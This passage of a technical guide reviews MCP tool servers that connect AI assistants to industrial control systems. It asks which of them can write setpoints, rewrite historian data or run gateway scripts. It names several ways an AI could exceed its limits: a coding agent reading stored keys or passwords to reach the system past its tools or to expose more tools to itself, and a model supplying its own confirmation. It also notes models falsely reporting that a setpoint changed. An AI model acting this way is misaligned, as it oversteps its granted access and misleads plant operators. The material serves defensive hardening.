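A developer who wants Copilot to explain the tank's datapoints therefore gets a tool that can also change them. If the developer's computer is on both the office network and the plant network, the tool server is available on both unless a firewall blocks it. Other people still need the token to use it. The extension's setup wizard generates a token, but the manual installation file contains the same placeholder as ETM's sample. Leaving that placeholder in place is riskier when other computers can reach the server.

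The wizard also writes a configuration file to `javascript/mcpServer/mcpWinCCOA/build/.env` in the project's folder. Its values may differ from the documented ones. For read-only use on one computer, `TOOLS` does not need `dp_create` or `dp_set`, and `MCP_HTTP_HOST` can be `127.0.0.1`, which limits connections to that computer.

The wizard can register the tool server as a manager with the start mode "always", so WinCC OA starts it with the project and it keeps running after the editor is closed. This is convenient on a test project, but if someone later copies the project, with its `.env` file, to the computer that runs the plant, the copy includes the tool server and `dp_set`.

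Scripts need a separate check because a WinCC OA script can change datapoints itself. One of the suggested requests is to have the assistant run a test script, though none of the five default entries is obviously for running scripts. If an installer adds an entry that runs scripts, the assistant may be able to change the setpoint of tank 3 even with `dp_set` removed.

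## Ignition, where a tool is a script on the plant gateway

Every tool in the MCP module for Ignition, Inductive Automation's SCADA platform, is a script that the plant's own staff write, whereas in WinCC OA a script is one of several ways to change a datapoint. Ignition runs on a central server called the gateway, which exchanges data with the controllers and supplies the operators' screens. Its tags are named values, like WinCC OA's datapoints, so a script that writes to tank 3's setpoint tag changes the tank's temperature. According to Inductive Automation and Tiger Data (2026), 69% of Fortune 100 companies use Ignition.

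### An empty module and a postponed release

Inductive Automation announced its MCP module at its conference in September 2025. On 13 February 2026, an employee told users that an early-access version was available (paul-griffith, 2026, *Anyone testing ChatGPT ability to rewrite JSON to create content?*). This version is free and unsupported. *MCP Module Early Access*, the forum thread that serves as its documentation, states that the module contains no ready-made tools. The company won't write a manual until version 1.0.

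That version was due in 2026, but according to later posts in *MCP Module Early Access*, it is now planned for February 2027, with Ignition 2027, the platform's next major release. It will have a web page for configuration and some tools made by the company. The early-access version will keep working on Ignition 8.3 but won't get new features.

The company hasn't published a list of those tools, so it isn't clear whether they will write to the control system. According to an employee's post in *Ignition MCP Server*, other Ignition modules will supply them, and an administrator maps tools from projects or modules to an MCP server. A configuration that names only a project should therefore exclude the new tools, but this is worth checking after an upgrade.

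Giornale di Brescia's *Ignition 2027 porta l’intelligenza artificiale nell’automazione industriale* reports that Ignition 2027 will also have a new module that lets companies build autonomous agents for plant processes. A restriction in the MCP module may not apply to those agents.

### The code determines what a tool can change

To make a tool, an engineer opens the Designer, Ignition's engineering software, creates a tool in a project, and gives it a description and a script. In simplified form, two tools for the tank could look like this:

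```python
def tank_temperature():
    return system.tag.readBlocking(["[default]Tank3/Temperature"])[0].value

def set_tank_temperature(value):
    if value < 55 or value > 80:
        return "Outside the permitted range"
    system.tag.writeBlocking(["[default]Tank3/Setpoint"], [value])
```

The second tool is much narrower than kukapay's `write_opcua_node`. It can change only one tag, and it rejects a value of 600 degrees. It is an excellent starting point for a plant where the assistant needs to make a few chosen changes.

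An advisory deployment needs more checking because the setup instructions have no separate category for read-only tools, so someone has to review each script. A tool called `check_tank` might read the temperature and also lower the setpoint if the tank is too warm. A script can also call functions in a shared library, so a write may not be visible in the script itself.

Database tools need the same care. One integrator in the forum thread said a customer wanted an assistant that turns typed questions into database queries. If the tool's script runs any SQL the model produces, and its database login permits updates, the model can change stored data as well as read it.

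### The wildcard in the sample configuration

An MCP server in Ignition gets its tools from a configuration file. Adapted to the tank and shortened, Inductive Automation's sample looks like this:

```json
{
  "title": "Tank assistant",
  "permissions": {
    "type": "AllOf",
    "securityLevels": [{ "name": "Authenticated", "children": [] }]
  },
  "tools": { "project/TankAdvice": "*" }
}
```

The asterisk exposes every tool in the project TankAdvice. The permissions admit any caller that the gateway has authenticated, whatever that caller's job.

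Suppose the project's only tools are `tank_temperature` and `tank_history`, which both read data. A month later, a colleague who may not know that the assistant exists adds `set_tank_temperature` to the same project to test the heater. The asterisk covers the new tool, so the assistant can now change the setpoint, although nobody has changed the assistant's configuration.

The sample also works with a list of names in place of the asterisk:

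```json
"tools": { "project/TankAdvice": ["tank_temperature", "tank_history"] }
```

The new tool then stays hidden from the assistant until someone adds its name. The list doesn't protect against changes to the scripts themselves:

| Change in the project | With `"*"` | With the list of names |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague adds `set_tank_temperature` | The assistant can write | The assistant still only reads |
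| A colleague adds a write to the script of `tank_temperature` | The assistant can write | The assistant can write |
| A colleague adds a write to a library function that `tank_history` calls | The assistant can write | The assistant can write |

Anyone with permission to edit the project can therefore give the assistant write access. Keeping the assistant's tools in a small, separate project that few people can edit reduces that risk.

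Inductive Automation does warn about the asterisk, but for a different reason. It says the setting is useful for testing but could lead to "context pollution", meaning that the model has to read too many tool descriptions. Users who later posted their configurations mostly kept the asterisk. Most of them were testing, but one used it on a project called launchpad-oee, which sounds like a working application (OEE is a common measure of how well equipment performs).

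The permissions apply to the whole MCP server. To give `set_tank_temperature` only to the operator, the plant can create two MCP servers with different addresses and require a different security level for each.

In practice, the sample's open permissions may not let any client connect. Clients identify themselves with an API key, and an employee replied in *MCP Module Early Access* that he believed such keys more or less don't work with only the basic "Authenticated" level. He advised creating a separate security level for the key, which is also safer. One user connected this way. Others reported in *MCP Module Early Access* over the summer that the gateway still refused every request, and one of them got the same refusal after opening a test server to the public.

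People who can't connect tend to loosen whatever security settings they find. Users in the thread turned off the requirement for encrypted connections, and one added the key's security level to the gateway's write permissions. If the fault is elsewhere, these changes can easily stay in place.

An API key with write permission on the gateway can change the MCP configuration. Inductive Automation offers a quick setup that uses such a key to authorize a single command, which sends the configuration to the gateway. The client also needs a key, and the instructions use the same placeholder for both. An installer who uses one key for both purposes stores a key with write permission in the client's settings. If the client can run commands on the computer, as coding agents can, the model could use that key to expose more tools to itself. Giving the client a second key without write permission on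 the gateway prevents this.

### What early users want

Inductive Automation asked people to fill in a survey before downloading the module. About 75% of respondents were controls or automation engineers, and more than 70% rated their skill with AI tools as intermediate to advanced. About 80% wanted agents to help develop projects, for example by writing scripts or building operator screens. Nearly as many wanted help with data analysis and troubleshooting.

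The respondents were early adopters of an unsupported test version, and the company didn't say how many there were. They answered before using the module. An operator or a plant manager might well put analysis first.

Still, the leading use requires an assistant that can make changes. A developer's assistant may never write to a tag directly, but a script it adds to an operator screen can do so when someone presses a button. This is ordinary development work on a test gateway, but on the gateway that runs the tank, a mistake in that script could change the setpoint days after the conversation.

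### Nodeblue's single flag

Outside developers have published servers with ready-made tools for Ignition. Nodeblue's *ignition-mcp-server* has 17 tools, most of which read project files and need no connection to a plant. If the installer supplies the gateway's address, the server can also read current and past tag values.

Two more tools, `write_tag` and `execute_script`, stay disabled unless someone starts the server with `--enable-writes`. Nodeblue warns that both can operate real equipment, and recommends them only for gateways outside production or for people who fully understand what the agent can affect. According to the project's release list, version 0.5 added this switch, two versions after the live tools, so an older installation may be able to write without it.

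The flag enables both tools, though they confer very different rights:

| | `write_tag` | `execute_script` |
|---|---|---|
| What the model supplies | A tag and a value | Python code |
| Lower the setpoint of tank 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Change every setpoint in the plant | One call for each tag | One call |
| Acknowledge an alarm | No | Yes |
| Create or delete tags | No | Yes |
| Run a database query | No | Yes |

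Scripts run on the gateway and can use Ignition's `system` functions, the same ones engineers use to build the plant's applications. To let its assistant adjust one setpoint, a plant has to enable this tool as well.

As with any general tool, "always allow" covers every later call to `execute_script`. An operator who chooses it for Nodeblue's harmless example, a line that reads a conveyor's speed, also approves scripts that write. The tool has no annotations, so its warning is in the description, which the client doesn't check when it applies its approval rules.

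The gateway is a better place to separate the two. Nodeblue's live tools send requests to endpoints, which are web addresses on the gateway that each run a script. An engineer creates them with Web Dev, an add-on that Inductive Automation's *Ignition Modules* describes as a way to program the gateway's web server directly. Nodeblue uses four endpoints, one each for reading tags, writing tags, running scripts and querying history. If the engineer creates only those for reading tags and querying history, `write_tag` and `execute_script` have no endpoint to call, even when someone has set the flag.

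Nodeblue's example for live reading logs in as `admin`, which has far more access than reading should need. The command for remote access makes the server listen on every network interface and includes no password or token for callers. With `--enable-writes` added, anyone on the network might be able to run scripts on the gateway. Nodeblue describes these writes as unaudited and offers audited, human-approved writes only in its commercial product, Nexus.

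### WhiskeyHouse's shared endpoint

WhiskeyHouse's Ignition server also sends its requests through Web Dev, but it uses one endpoint for both reading and writing tags. Its *WebDev Endpoint Setup Guide* gives the script for the engineer to paste into the gateway. Without the details, it works like this:

```python
def doPost(request, session):
    data = json.loads(request["data"])
    if "paths" in data:
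        return read_tags(data["paths"])
    elif "tagPath" in data:
        return write_tag(data["tagPath"], data["value"])
```

The body of the request determines what happens. The first of these reads the tank's temperature, and the second changes its setpoint:

```json
{ "paths": ["[default]Tank3/Temperature"] }
{ "tagPath": "[default]Tank3/Setpoint", "value": 60 }
```

If the plant wants an advisory assistant, it might set the client to hide the `write_tag` tool from the model. The model can then no longer call the tool, but the endpoint still accepts the second request from any other program that can reach it, such as a colleague's client without the filter or a coding agent that finds the gateway's login in the tool server's settings. An engineer can close this route by deleting the last two lines of the simplified script, which leaves the gateway with no code for writing a tag at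 that address.

Other endpoints in the guide combine reading and changing too:

| Endpoint | Reads | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| `tags` | Current values | Writes a value |
| `tagConfig` | Tag settings and types | Creates, edits and deletes tags |
| `alarms` | Active and past alarms | Acknowledges alarms |
| `tagHistory` | Stored values | Nothing |
| `scriptExec` | Anything a script can read | Anything a script can change |

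A model with a sufficiently privileged key may be able to restore deleted write branches using `set_project_resource`, a tool on WhiskeyHouse's server. The endpoint scripts that contained those branches are part of a project, and the tool changes project resources through the gateway's built-in web interface, without needing a Web Dev endpoint.

Another fault in the guide's writing script is that it ignores the quality code Ignition returns for each write and returns "ok" with the requested value. If the controller rejects the new setpoint, the model may still report that the tank is now set to 60 degrees.

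Authentication is the weakest part of the setup. None of the guide's five deployment steps, from opening the Designer to publishing the script, restricts who may call the endpoint, and the script doesn't check the caller either. Near the end, the guide recommends protecting all endpoints with logins, roles and network restrictions. Only the checklist for running scripts includes an explicit instruction to require authentication on the endpoint, which suggests that Ignition doesn't require it by default.

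An engineer who follows only the guide's steps could leave an endpoint that lets anyone on the network set tank 3's temperature. The guide's test wouldn't reveal this because it sends a user name and password, and an endpoint that ignores logins would respond the same way as one that checks them. Repeating the test without a login would show whether the endpoint requires one.

WhiskeyHouse gives `run_gateway_script` its own setting, separate from ordinary writes and off by default, so a plant can allow setpoint changes without allowing arbitrary Python. The endpoint's safeguards are weaker than they appear. It accepts a time limit of up to 60 seconds and logs it, but never stops a script that exceeds it. The log also records a shortened hash of the code, which an investigator could use to confirm that a known script ran, but not to recover an unknown one.

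### Enabling writes in order to read

A third server, by a developer who publishes as jsgorana, has stricter controls than either of these. According to Socket's *ignition-mcp*, its write tools do not run unless `IGNITION_ALLOW_WRITES` is true and the call includes `confirm=true`. The model supplies `confirm=true` itself, and the models in Yao and colleagues' trials set arguments like this without asking anyone. A plant can also restrict tag writes to an allowlist, such as the tags of tank 3, but the list is unset by default.

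Ignition's built-in web interface doesn't provide current tag values, so the server reads them through a small project on the gateway, called the bridge. In the quick start, the assistant installs the bridge. This counts as a write, so the user must first set `IGNITION_ALLOW_WRITES` to true, even if they only want to read tag values.

The quick start has no step for setting it back. Someone who only wants to ask why tank 3 is warm can follow every step and end up with an assistant that may also change the setpoint. Installing the bridge by hand, which jsgorana documents separately, should avoid this.

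## Historian connectors that can read and write

The history tools for Ignition only look up stored values. A historian's programming interface usually lets a client change them too, because plants need to fill gaps, correct readings from faulty sensors and store the results of calculations. A tool server connected to such an interface may be able to alter the record of what happened in tank 3. In some plants, a value the tool server stores also goes to the controller.

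### Adding, replacing and removing readings

The PI System, a historian from the industrial software company AVEVA, has two main parts. The Data Archive stores time-stamped values in named series called points. The Asset Framework (AF) describes the equipment. For example, it might have an element for tank 3 with attributes such as temperature. Other programs can access both parts through the PI Web API.

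To store a value, a client sends a POST request with a time and a number, as AVEVA's *Stream UpdateValue* describes. Suppose the tank was at 58 degrees at 2 a.m. and a client sends 75 for that moment. The result depends on an option in the request, for which AVEVA's *AFUpdateOption Enumeration* defines these choices, among others:

| Option | If 58 is stored for 2 a.m. | If nothing is stored for 2 a.m. |
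|---|---|---|
| Replace (default) | 75 overwrites 58 and gets a "Substituted" flag | Adds 75 |
| Insert | Keeps 58 and adds 75 | Adds 75 |
| NoReplace | Keeps 58 and ignores 75 | Adds 75 |
| ReplaceOnly | 75 overwrites 58 | Ignores 75 |
| Remove | Deletes 58 | Does nothing |

A tool that leaves the option out overwrites readings. The flag at least marks the change, but a value added in a gap replaces nothing and so shouldn't get one. If the model gets the time wrong by a second, the history will contain both 58 and 75, with no flag on either. (OPC UA's HistoryUpdate offers a similar choice of actions.)

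Some attributes, such as the tank's maximum temperature, hold a fixed setting instead of a series. The PI Web API ignores the option for these attributes, and the same call changes the description of the equipment.

Clients can also add to that description. AVEVA's *Batch Execute* documents a call that carries several requests, each with its own HTTP method. The sample call creates an element, gives it an attribute and looks up the values of two existing points.

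GE's Proficy Historian has similar functions. GE's *Overview of the Historian REST APIs* lists calls that add, rename and delete tags, change their configuration and write data to them. A client can delete a tag permanently by setting one option to true, according to GE's *Delete Tag API*. GE's separate User API lets programs read and write data, but they can only read the tags themselves. GE notes that the server's security settings limit what those programs can do.

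A plant might block changes at a gateway by allowing only GET requests, which normally just read. That would stop GE's delete call, which uses the DELETE method. It would also stop some harmless queries, because PI's batch call uses POST even when every request inside it reads, and GE's *REST APIs for Managing Tag Data* includes a POST version of the query for raw values. If the gateway lets POST through to PI, it has to inspect each request's address and the contents of any batch to keep writes out.

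PI has its own read-only switch, `DisableWrites`, which is false by default. When it is true, clients can't modify the PI System through the PI Web API, according to AVEVA's *Read-only mode*. AVEVA's list of settings describes the switch more narrowly, as disabling writes to AF, so an administrator should test whether it also blocks writing a new value to an ordinary point.

The switch affects every program that uses the same PI Web API. *node-red-contrib-piwebapi* is an add-on that connects PI to Node-RED, a tool for linking data sources. Amort tells users to set the switch to false for one of the add-on's functions. A plant that needs this add-on could run a second copy of the PI Web API for the assistant, with writes disabled. The assistant couldn't use a batch to get around the restriction, because the requests in a batch always run on the copy that received them.

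### Four connectors

The four connectors below differ in how much their makers have released:

| Connector | Status | Operations | Login | What "read-only" describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| indyiq-pi-mcp | Published, version 2.0.4 | Search and read assets, points, events and time series | PI user name and password | The tools |
| Timebase's MCP server | Beta, built into the historian | "Access and analyze" data, with no published tool list | None in the sample configuration | Flow Software makes no such claim |
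| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' PI server | Built in-house, presented at a conference | Access to AF tags, time series and events | Not stated | No such claim |
| AVEVA Historian with MCP | Presented in September 2026, no release date given | Supply time series to AI models | Not stated | No such claim |

Pkg Stats' *indyiq-pi-mcp* describes the only one of these connectors that its maker calls read-only. The connector's eight tools cover the main parts of PI, and according to the documentation, none of them writes to the PI Web API. One tool, `pi_session`, saves settings such as the active database, but only for the tool server's own session.

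Each user's client starts its own copy of the tool server with the user name and password from that user's settings. This avoids the shared engineer's login from the earlier example, as long as people enter their own accounts. The documentation has no instruction to use a read-only account, and PI accepts writes over the same web interface from an account with write permission. *AVEVA PI System Integration*, a guide from the industrial connection software maker Cybus, describes writing values to a point with such an account.

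One sample configuration, for the coding agent Claude Code, puts the PI password in the agent's settings file. If the password is for an engineer's account, the agent could read it and send its own POST request to PI without using any of the eight tools.

The same sample approves all eight tools in advance, so the user never sees an approval prompt. This seems reasonable for tools that only read. But `pi_system` includes a `batch` resource, and it is undocumented whether the tool removes write requests from a batch. If it forwards them, the model could change PI through a tool that the user has already approved. An installer can check by sending a batch that creates an element on a test server. PI would reject write requests in any case if the account lacked write permission.

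The MCP server for Timebase, a historian from Flow Software, runs inside the historian itself. Flow Software's *Historian MCP Server* gives the server's address but describes its tools only in general terms, so an installer has to request the tool list to find out whether any of them can write. The sample configuration connects over unencrypted HTTP and contains no password or token.

Even if all the MCP tools are read-only, clients can use the historian's web interface to create and configure datasets and tags and to write tag data, according to Flow Software's *Historian REST API*. Flow Software's *Deleting Datasets via the API* explains how to delete a dataset and all its history. Another version of *Historian REST API* states that the release it describes requires no authentication for this interface and puts it on port 4511, which is also the MCP server's default port. On such an installation,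 a firewall rule that lets the assistant's computer reach the MCP server also lets any program on that computer rewrite or delete the history.

Flow Software also offers a way to close this gap. Its *Timebase Historian* describes Timebase Pulse, a companion product that issues tokens and controls who can write data. A plant should test whether those controls also cover requests through the MCP server.

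Mitsubishi Heavy Industries built its own PI tool server to help maintain a fleet of gas turbines it monitors worldwide. According to AVEVA's *Mitsubishi Heavy Industries*, a conference abstract, AI agents can use the server to query tags, time series and event frames, which are PI's records of events with a start and an end. All the uses named in the abstract involve reading, which suggests that the server only reads data, though it could easily have a write function as well.

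AVEVA Historian is a separate product from PI. In a conference session on 2 September 2026, AVEVA presented an MCP connection that would supply Historian data to language models for analysis, questions in ordinary language and "automated decision support". The session description calls the connection secure but gives no details of its security. The session demonstrated AVEVA's plans, and plants can't yet assess the connection's default settings.

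### One setpoint through an output point

Most historian data travels from the plant to the archive through a program that AVEVA calls an interface. Some interfaces can also send data the other way. According to AVEVA's *Output points*, an output point is a PI point whose new values the interface sends to an outside system, such as a PLC.

Suppose the plant's PI interface connects to an OPC server for tank 3. (The interface in this example uses OPC DA, the predecessor of OPC UA.) Following AVEVA's *Learn about output point configurations*, an engineer could create this output point for the setpoint:

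| Attribute | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `tag` | `TANK3_SP_OUT` | The point's name |
| `pointsource` | `OPC` | Matches the point source of the interface |
| `location1` | 1 | Selects the copy of the interface that handles the point |
| `location3` | 2 | Makes it an output point |
| `instrumenttag` | `Tank3.Setpoint` | The item to write on the OPC server |
| `sourcetag` | Blank | New values in this point trigger the output |

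The setpoint is 75, and the point's last value has a time stamp of 10:00. At 10:05 the assistant stores 60 in `TANK3_SP_OUT` through the PI Web API:

```json
{ "Timestamp": "2026-10-07T10:05:00Z", "Value": 60 }
```

PI checks that the assistant's account may write to the point, then stores the value. The interface detects a value with a newer time stamp and writes 60 to `Tank3.Setpoint`. The OPC server checks the interface's permissions, which must allow writing for the output point to work, and passes the value to the PLC. The tank starts to cool, although the assistant has no login to the OPC server and never sent it a request.

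The time stamp has to be newer than the last one, but the value can be the same. Suppose an operator has since used the control screen to lower the setpoint to 70. If the assistant then stores 75 in PI again, perhaps because a user asked it to update the record, the interface sends 75 and overrides the operator.

An output point can also take its values from another point, named in `sourcetag`. That second point can look like any other tag. An advisory assistant might store its recommended temperature in a point called `TANK3_ADVICE`, where operators can read it. If an engineer later enters `TANK3_ADVICE` as the `sourcetag` of `TANK3_SP_OUT`, every new recommendation becomes a command to the tank, even though the assistant's tools, login and instructions haven't changed.

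By default, the interface sends an output point's current value when the interface starts or when someone edits the point, according to AVEVA's *Outputs*. The tank could therefore receive last week's recommendation as soon as the engineer saves an edit. The `/sio` setting suppresses these initial outputs.

Rockwell Automation, like AVEVA, offers this feature. Its *Configure Trigger Input and Output points* describes output points that send data from the FactoryTalk Historian ME archive to a controller. Rockwell warns that the values arrive after a variable delay and that output points are only for monitoring. This warning is guidance for engineers, and the values still reach the controller.

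### Where the command stops

If the plant has no output point for the setpoint, the same request can change only the archive. The assistant can store 60 in the point that records tank 3's temperature, which makes the history wrong, but the PLC receives nothing and the sensor's next measurement arrives as usual.

Other settings stop the command too:

| Situation | Does PI store the 60? | Does the tank's setpoint change? |
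|---|---|---|
| Output point configured as above | Yes | Yes |
| No output point | Yes, in an ordinary point | No |
| Read-only version of the interface | Yes | No |
| Interface started with `/NoOutputs` | Yes | No |
| Output allowlist that omits the point | Yes | No |
| Time stamp of 2 a.m. last night | Yes, as an old value | No |
| Account without permission to write to the point | No | No |

In most of these cases the assistant can read 60 back from PI and report that the setpoint is now 60, although the tank is still heating to 75. Even when the interface sends the value, a success status doesn't prove the equipment changed. AVEVA advises creating a separate input point that reads the setpoint back from the plant and comparing that reading with the value sent.

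The absence of output points is the weakest of these barriers, because any account with permission to create or edit PI points, including an assistant's, can add one. With the read-only version of the interface, a new output point would have no effect, since the software has no functions for writing to the plant. AVEVA's *Overview of Read-Only and Read-Write interfaces* strongly recommends this version and describes it as sufficient for most plants. If an interface has no read-only version, an administrator can tick "Disable all outputs from PI", which has the same effect as `/NoOutputs`.

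Some plants need output points, for example to send a calculated target to a controller. AVEVA recommends that these plants use an allowlist, a file that names each approved output point and the item it may write to. The allowlist is off by default. AVEVA's *Whitelist output points for a Read-Write interface* mentions no limits on the values that an approved point may send.

No single attribute marks existing output points in every interface. The OPC DA interface marks them with a 2 in `location3`. For DNP3, a protocol common among electricity and water utilities, AVEVA's *Output points* gives a 0 in `location4`. The simplest check is the interface's log, which shows at start-up how many input and output points the interface has loaded. An auditor then needs to look up the `sourcetag` of each output point, because the assistant may be allowed to write to the source point even if it can't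 write to the output point.

### Decisions based on altered history

A false reading can affect the plant, even without an output point, if a person or program acts on it. Suppose an optimizer, a program that looks for better operating settings, raises tank 3's setpoint whenever the average overnight temperature falls below 72 degrees. Last night's four readings were 75, 74, 58 and 75, an average of 70.5. The assistant takes the 58 for a sensor fault and replaces it with 75. The average rises to 74.75, so the optimizer does not raise the setpoint.

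If the 58 was correct, the heater may have a problem, and the same change hides it from the staff. A quality report drawn from the historian would show that the food stayed hot all night, and a manager could release it for sale. The OPC UA server isn't involved, so an observer login there doesn't help.

Engineering tools routinely let users overwrite old readings. An example from MathWorks, which makes the calculation software MATLAB, replaces two past values of a temperature tag with a single command. Companies also use historians to pass results from one program or department to another. MathWorks' *MATLAB Interface for AVEVA PI System* suggests writing the results of an analysis back to AF for use in reports and on AVEVA's displays. AVEVA quotes a data scientist at the energy company Eni as saying that staff sometimes store the output of machine-learning models in PI so that everyone in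 the company can use it. A person or program that later reads such a value may not know that a model produced it.

In many cases people still decide whether to act on such a number, but suppliers are starting to offer systems that act by themselves. Zawya's *AVEVA announces collaboration with Snowflake to accelerate industrial AI* reproduces a press release about agents that use plant data, for example to reduce energy costs. The agents would run routine optimizations on their own and send critical decisions to an operator for approval. This is a supplier's description of what customers could build, and the release gives no results from a working plant. A changed reading could lead to an automatic adjustment if the agent classed that adjustment as routine. An operator asked to approve a larger change would probably look at the same altered history.

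PI's "Substituted" flag gives some protection if the optimizer or the report checks it. A plant could have the optimizer ignore flagged readings or ask an engineer about them. But the flag wouldn't reveal a false value that filled a gap or that the assistant stored before the real measurement arrived.

If an assistant only explains temperatures, giving it an account that can read PI but not write to it prevents these changes. An assistant that stores recommendations needs write access to the points that hold them, such as `TANK3_ADVICE`, but not to any measurement. The plant has to keep track of which programs read those points. If an optimizer uses one as an input, the advice becomes part of the control system, much as a value written to an output point does.

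## Tool servers for controllers and engineering software

A value stored in a historian reaches the controller only if an engineer has set up an output point for it. Some tool servers skip the historian and write to the controller directly. Others operate the engineering software, where a model can change the program and load the new version into the controller.

### A Rockwell server without a login

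logix-mcp connects a model to ControlLogix and CompactLogix controllers from Rockwell Automation. Its eight tools find controllers on the network, identify them, list their tags, read one tag or several, write one tag or several, and close a connection. Glama's *logix-mcp* describes the writes as "unrestricted by design", with no read-only switch, no trial mode and no allowlist of tags. The developer recommends starting with a test controller.

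Each tool takes the controller's address as an argument, so a model asked about tank 3 can also write to any other Rockwell controller that the computer can reach.

The setup instructions for logix-mcp contain no user name or password. The server uses the pycomm3 library, whose *Basic Reading and Writing Tag Examples* shows a program opening a connection with only an address and changing a tag in the next line. This setup has no equivalent of an observer login, which is the best safeguard on an OPC UA server.

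Tag settings offer some protection. In Rockwell's engineering software, an engineer can set a tag's external access to read/write, read only or none, and logix-mcp's tag list includes this setting. Read-only access suits the tank's measured temperature but is impractical for the setpoint, because the setting applies to every outside program, including the operators' screens. A firewall would block the assistant's reads as well as its writes. To keep the assistant from changing the setpoint, the plant has to hide both write tools in the client or choose another tool server.

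The tools' names could also mislead someone who has to approve a call, because they begin with `studio5000`, after Studio 5000, the software in which engineers edit Rockwell projects. logix-mcp doesn't touch project files. Its `studio5000_write_tag` tool changes the running controller immediately, but a user might think it changes a project file.

### Permissions and a shared login on Siemens controllers

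ThinkPLC-MCP connects to the web server built into Siemens S7-1200 and S7-1500 controllers. That web server requires a login and has separate permissions for different actions. The program's code, which Glama reproduces, has 23 tools, and their descriptions name the permission that each one needs:

| Tool | Example at the tank | Permission on the controller |
|---|---|---|
| `PlcProgram-Read` | Read the temperature | `read_value` |
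| `PlcProgram-Write-Number` | Lower the setpoint | `write_value` |
| `Plc-RequestChangeOperatingMode` | Stop the PLC | `change_operating_mode` |
| `Plc-SetSystemTime` | Change the PLC's clock | `change_time_settings` |
| `Alarms-Acknowledge` | Acknowledge the high-temperature alarm | `acknowledge_alarms` |

If the assistant's account has only the `read_value` and `read_diagnostics` permissions, the controller refuses the other actions in the table, even though the model still has the tools for them. An engineer can check the account with `Api-GetPermissions`, which lists the actions the account may perform. On an OPC UA server, the same check can require a trial write.

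A tool filter takes more care because there are separate tools for writing true-or-false values, numbers and text. If only `PlcProgram-Write-Number` is hidden, the model can still switch off a pump by writing a true-or-false value. The tools also have no annotations.

Stopping the PLC affects everything it controls, not just tank 3. The tool sends only a request, and the controller's mode selector can prevent the change. But if the PLC returns no error, the tool replies that the request was "successfully completed". A model could easily take this to mean that the PLC has stopped. To check whether it has, the model has to call `Plc-ReadOperatingMode`.

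The login is the weak point. According to Glama's *ThinkPLC-MCP*, the installer can store a user name and password in a configuration file, and the program then logs in by itself. But the `Api-Login` tool lets the model log in with any other account whose password it has, and the new login replaces the old one for the whole program. If an engineer gives the assistant her password to make one change, an analyst who later uses the same running program also has the engineer's permissions.

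A small bug makes this worse. The program repeats its automatic login every minute, but `Api-Login` saves the new password under a different name from the one the automatic login reads. The next automatic login therefore uses the engineer's user name with the old account's password and fails. The failure leaves her login in place, so the program doesn't return to the observer account. The failed attempts continue every minute, which the PLC might treat as an attack on her account. An installer who stores an observer login can avoid all this by hiding `Api-Login`.

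The code also calls the server "WinCC Unified Core XT", a name probably left over from another project. WinCC Unified is Siemens SCADA software, so a client that shows this name in its approval prompt would wrongly indicate that the call goes to the SCADA system, when it goes straight to the PLC.

### WAGO's settings and Adsify's tokens

The PyPI package *wago-plc-mcp-server* documents 13 tools for the management interface of controllers made by WAGO. This interface covers matters such as firmware, network settings and the clock, so a model can answer questions such as which of 16 controllers have old firmware. The tools give no access to process values, so the model can't read the tank's temperature or lower its setpoint. It also can't edit the control program.

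It can still interrupt the heating. The `invoke_method` tool can start a firmware update, which the documentation lists as potentially disruptive, along with a reboot. While the controller restarts, its program isn't controlling the tank. The same tool synchronises the clock, a routine job, so a filter on tool names has to allow both or block both.

The `set_parameters` tool can enable SSH, which gives a user a command line on the controller. This opens a route that the tool server doesn't control, even though changing the setting doesn't itself move a valve. The sample configuration for Claude Desktop contains the user name `admin` and the factory password `wago`. If the client can run commands on the computer and the plant hasn't changed that password, the model may be able to log in. The program warns at startup when it detects the factory password.

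The developer repeatedly assures users that the assistant will ask for confirmation before it writes. But the documented arguments of `set_parameters` are only the controller's address and the new values, and `invoke_method` has no confirmation argument either. Confirmation therefore seems to depend on the client's approval prompt and on the model, whose guidance on confirmation comes from an optional instruction file. If an installer skips that file, or a user chooses "always allow", the user may never be asked to confirm a write.

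The server logs every write with the time, the value and part of the caller's key. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so an investigator can detect a deletion.

Adsify, whose name suggests Beckhoff's ADS protocol, can write to the control program's variables. Adsify's *MCP Server* lists ten tools, of which only `write_variable` changes a value. The MCP server is off by default. In production, every tool requires a token with read access, and `write_variable` also requires write access.

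The plant can therefore give the analyst a token for reading and the operator one for writing. The analyst's client still lists `write_variable`, but the call fails from any client because Adsify checks the token. The PLC receives only Adsify's connection, which must allow writing for the operator to change anything.

Adsify skips authentication in development mode if the installer hasn't configured an authority, the service that issues tokens. The documented command for adding the server to Claude Code contains no token, so it should work only when authentication is skipped. If a production system rejects the connection, the installer could fix the problem by adding a token or removing the authority, but removing the authority would probably let anyone who can reach the server write to the controller. Calling `write_variable` without a token on a test controller shows whether authentication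 is active.

### What "read-only by default" means in MCP PLC Core

MCP PLC Core supports Siemens controllers and any that use Modbus TCP, a simple and very common industrial protocol. For others, a developer can write an adapter that translates between the tools and the controller. Glama's *MCP PLC Core* lists this safety feature first: "Read-only by default — no writes without explicit tool call". It also lists a tool for writing setpoints, which it labels "safe!", and gives the example of setting a temperature to 35 °C.

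The claim is true in the narrow sense that the server won't change a setpoint when it starts or reads the temperature. But almost any tool server meets that standard, including logix-mcp, which writes only when a client calls one of its write tools.

The model makes the explicit call, and it can do so by mistake or because of a planted command. "Read-only by default" usually means that someone has to change a setting before writing is possible, as with Nodeblue's `--enable-writes`. None of the settings listed for MCP PLC Core turns writing on or off. They are the controller's address and port, the adapter, and two numbers that locate a Siemens controller's processor.

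The developer also offers minimum and maximum values for setpoints. A program that starts the server can set them like this:

```ts
limits: {
  temperature: { min: 0, max: 50 },
  pressure: { min: 0, max: 10 },
}
```

These limits would stop a write of 600 degrees, though the plant would have to raise the maximum because tank 3 runs at 75. The example sets no limit on the sample adapter's speed setpoint. The quick start launches the server from the command line and shows no way to set limits there, so an installer who follows it may have none.

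Another listed protection is that the server writes only to setpoints and never directly to inputs or outputs. With a custom adapter, that protection depends entirely on the adapter's author, because the server passes on a name and a number and the author's code determines where the number is written.

The adapter can also make the installation read-only in the ordinary sense:

```ts
async writeSetpoint(parameter: string, value: number) {
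  return false;
}
```

The write tool stays in the list, but its code no longer sends anything to the controller. This protects the tank only from this server, because Modbus TCP has no login and any other program on the network can still write to the same setpoint.

### From an edited project to a running controller

The servers described so far change values or settings but not the control program. An engineer changes the program by editing a project, a set of files that describes the controller's hardware and software. A change to the project does not affect the plant until someone loads it into the PLC.

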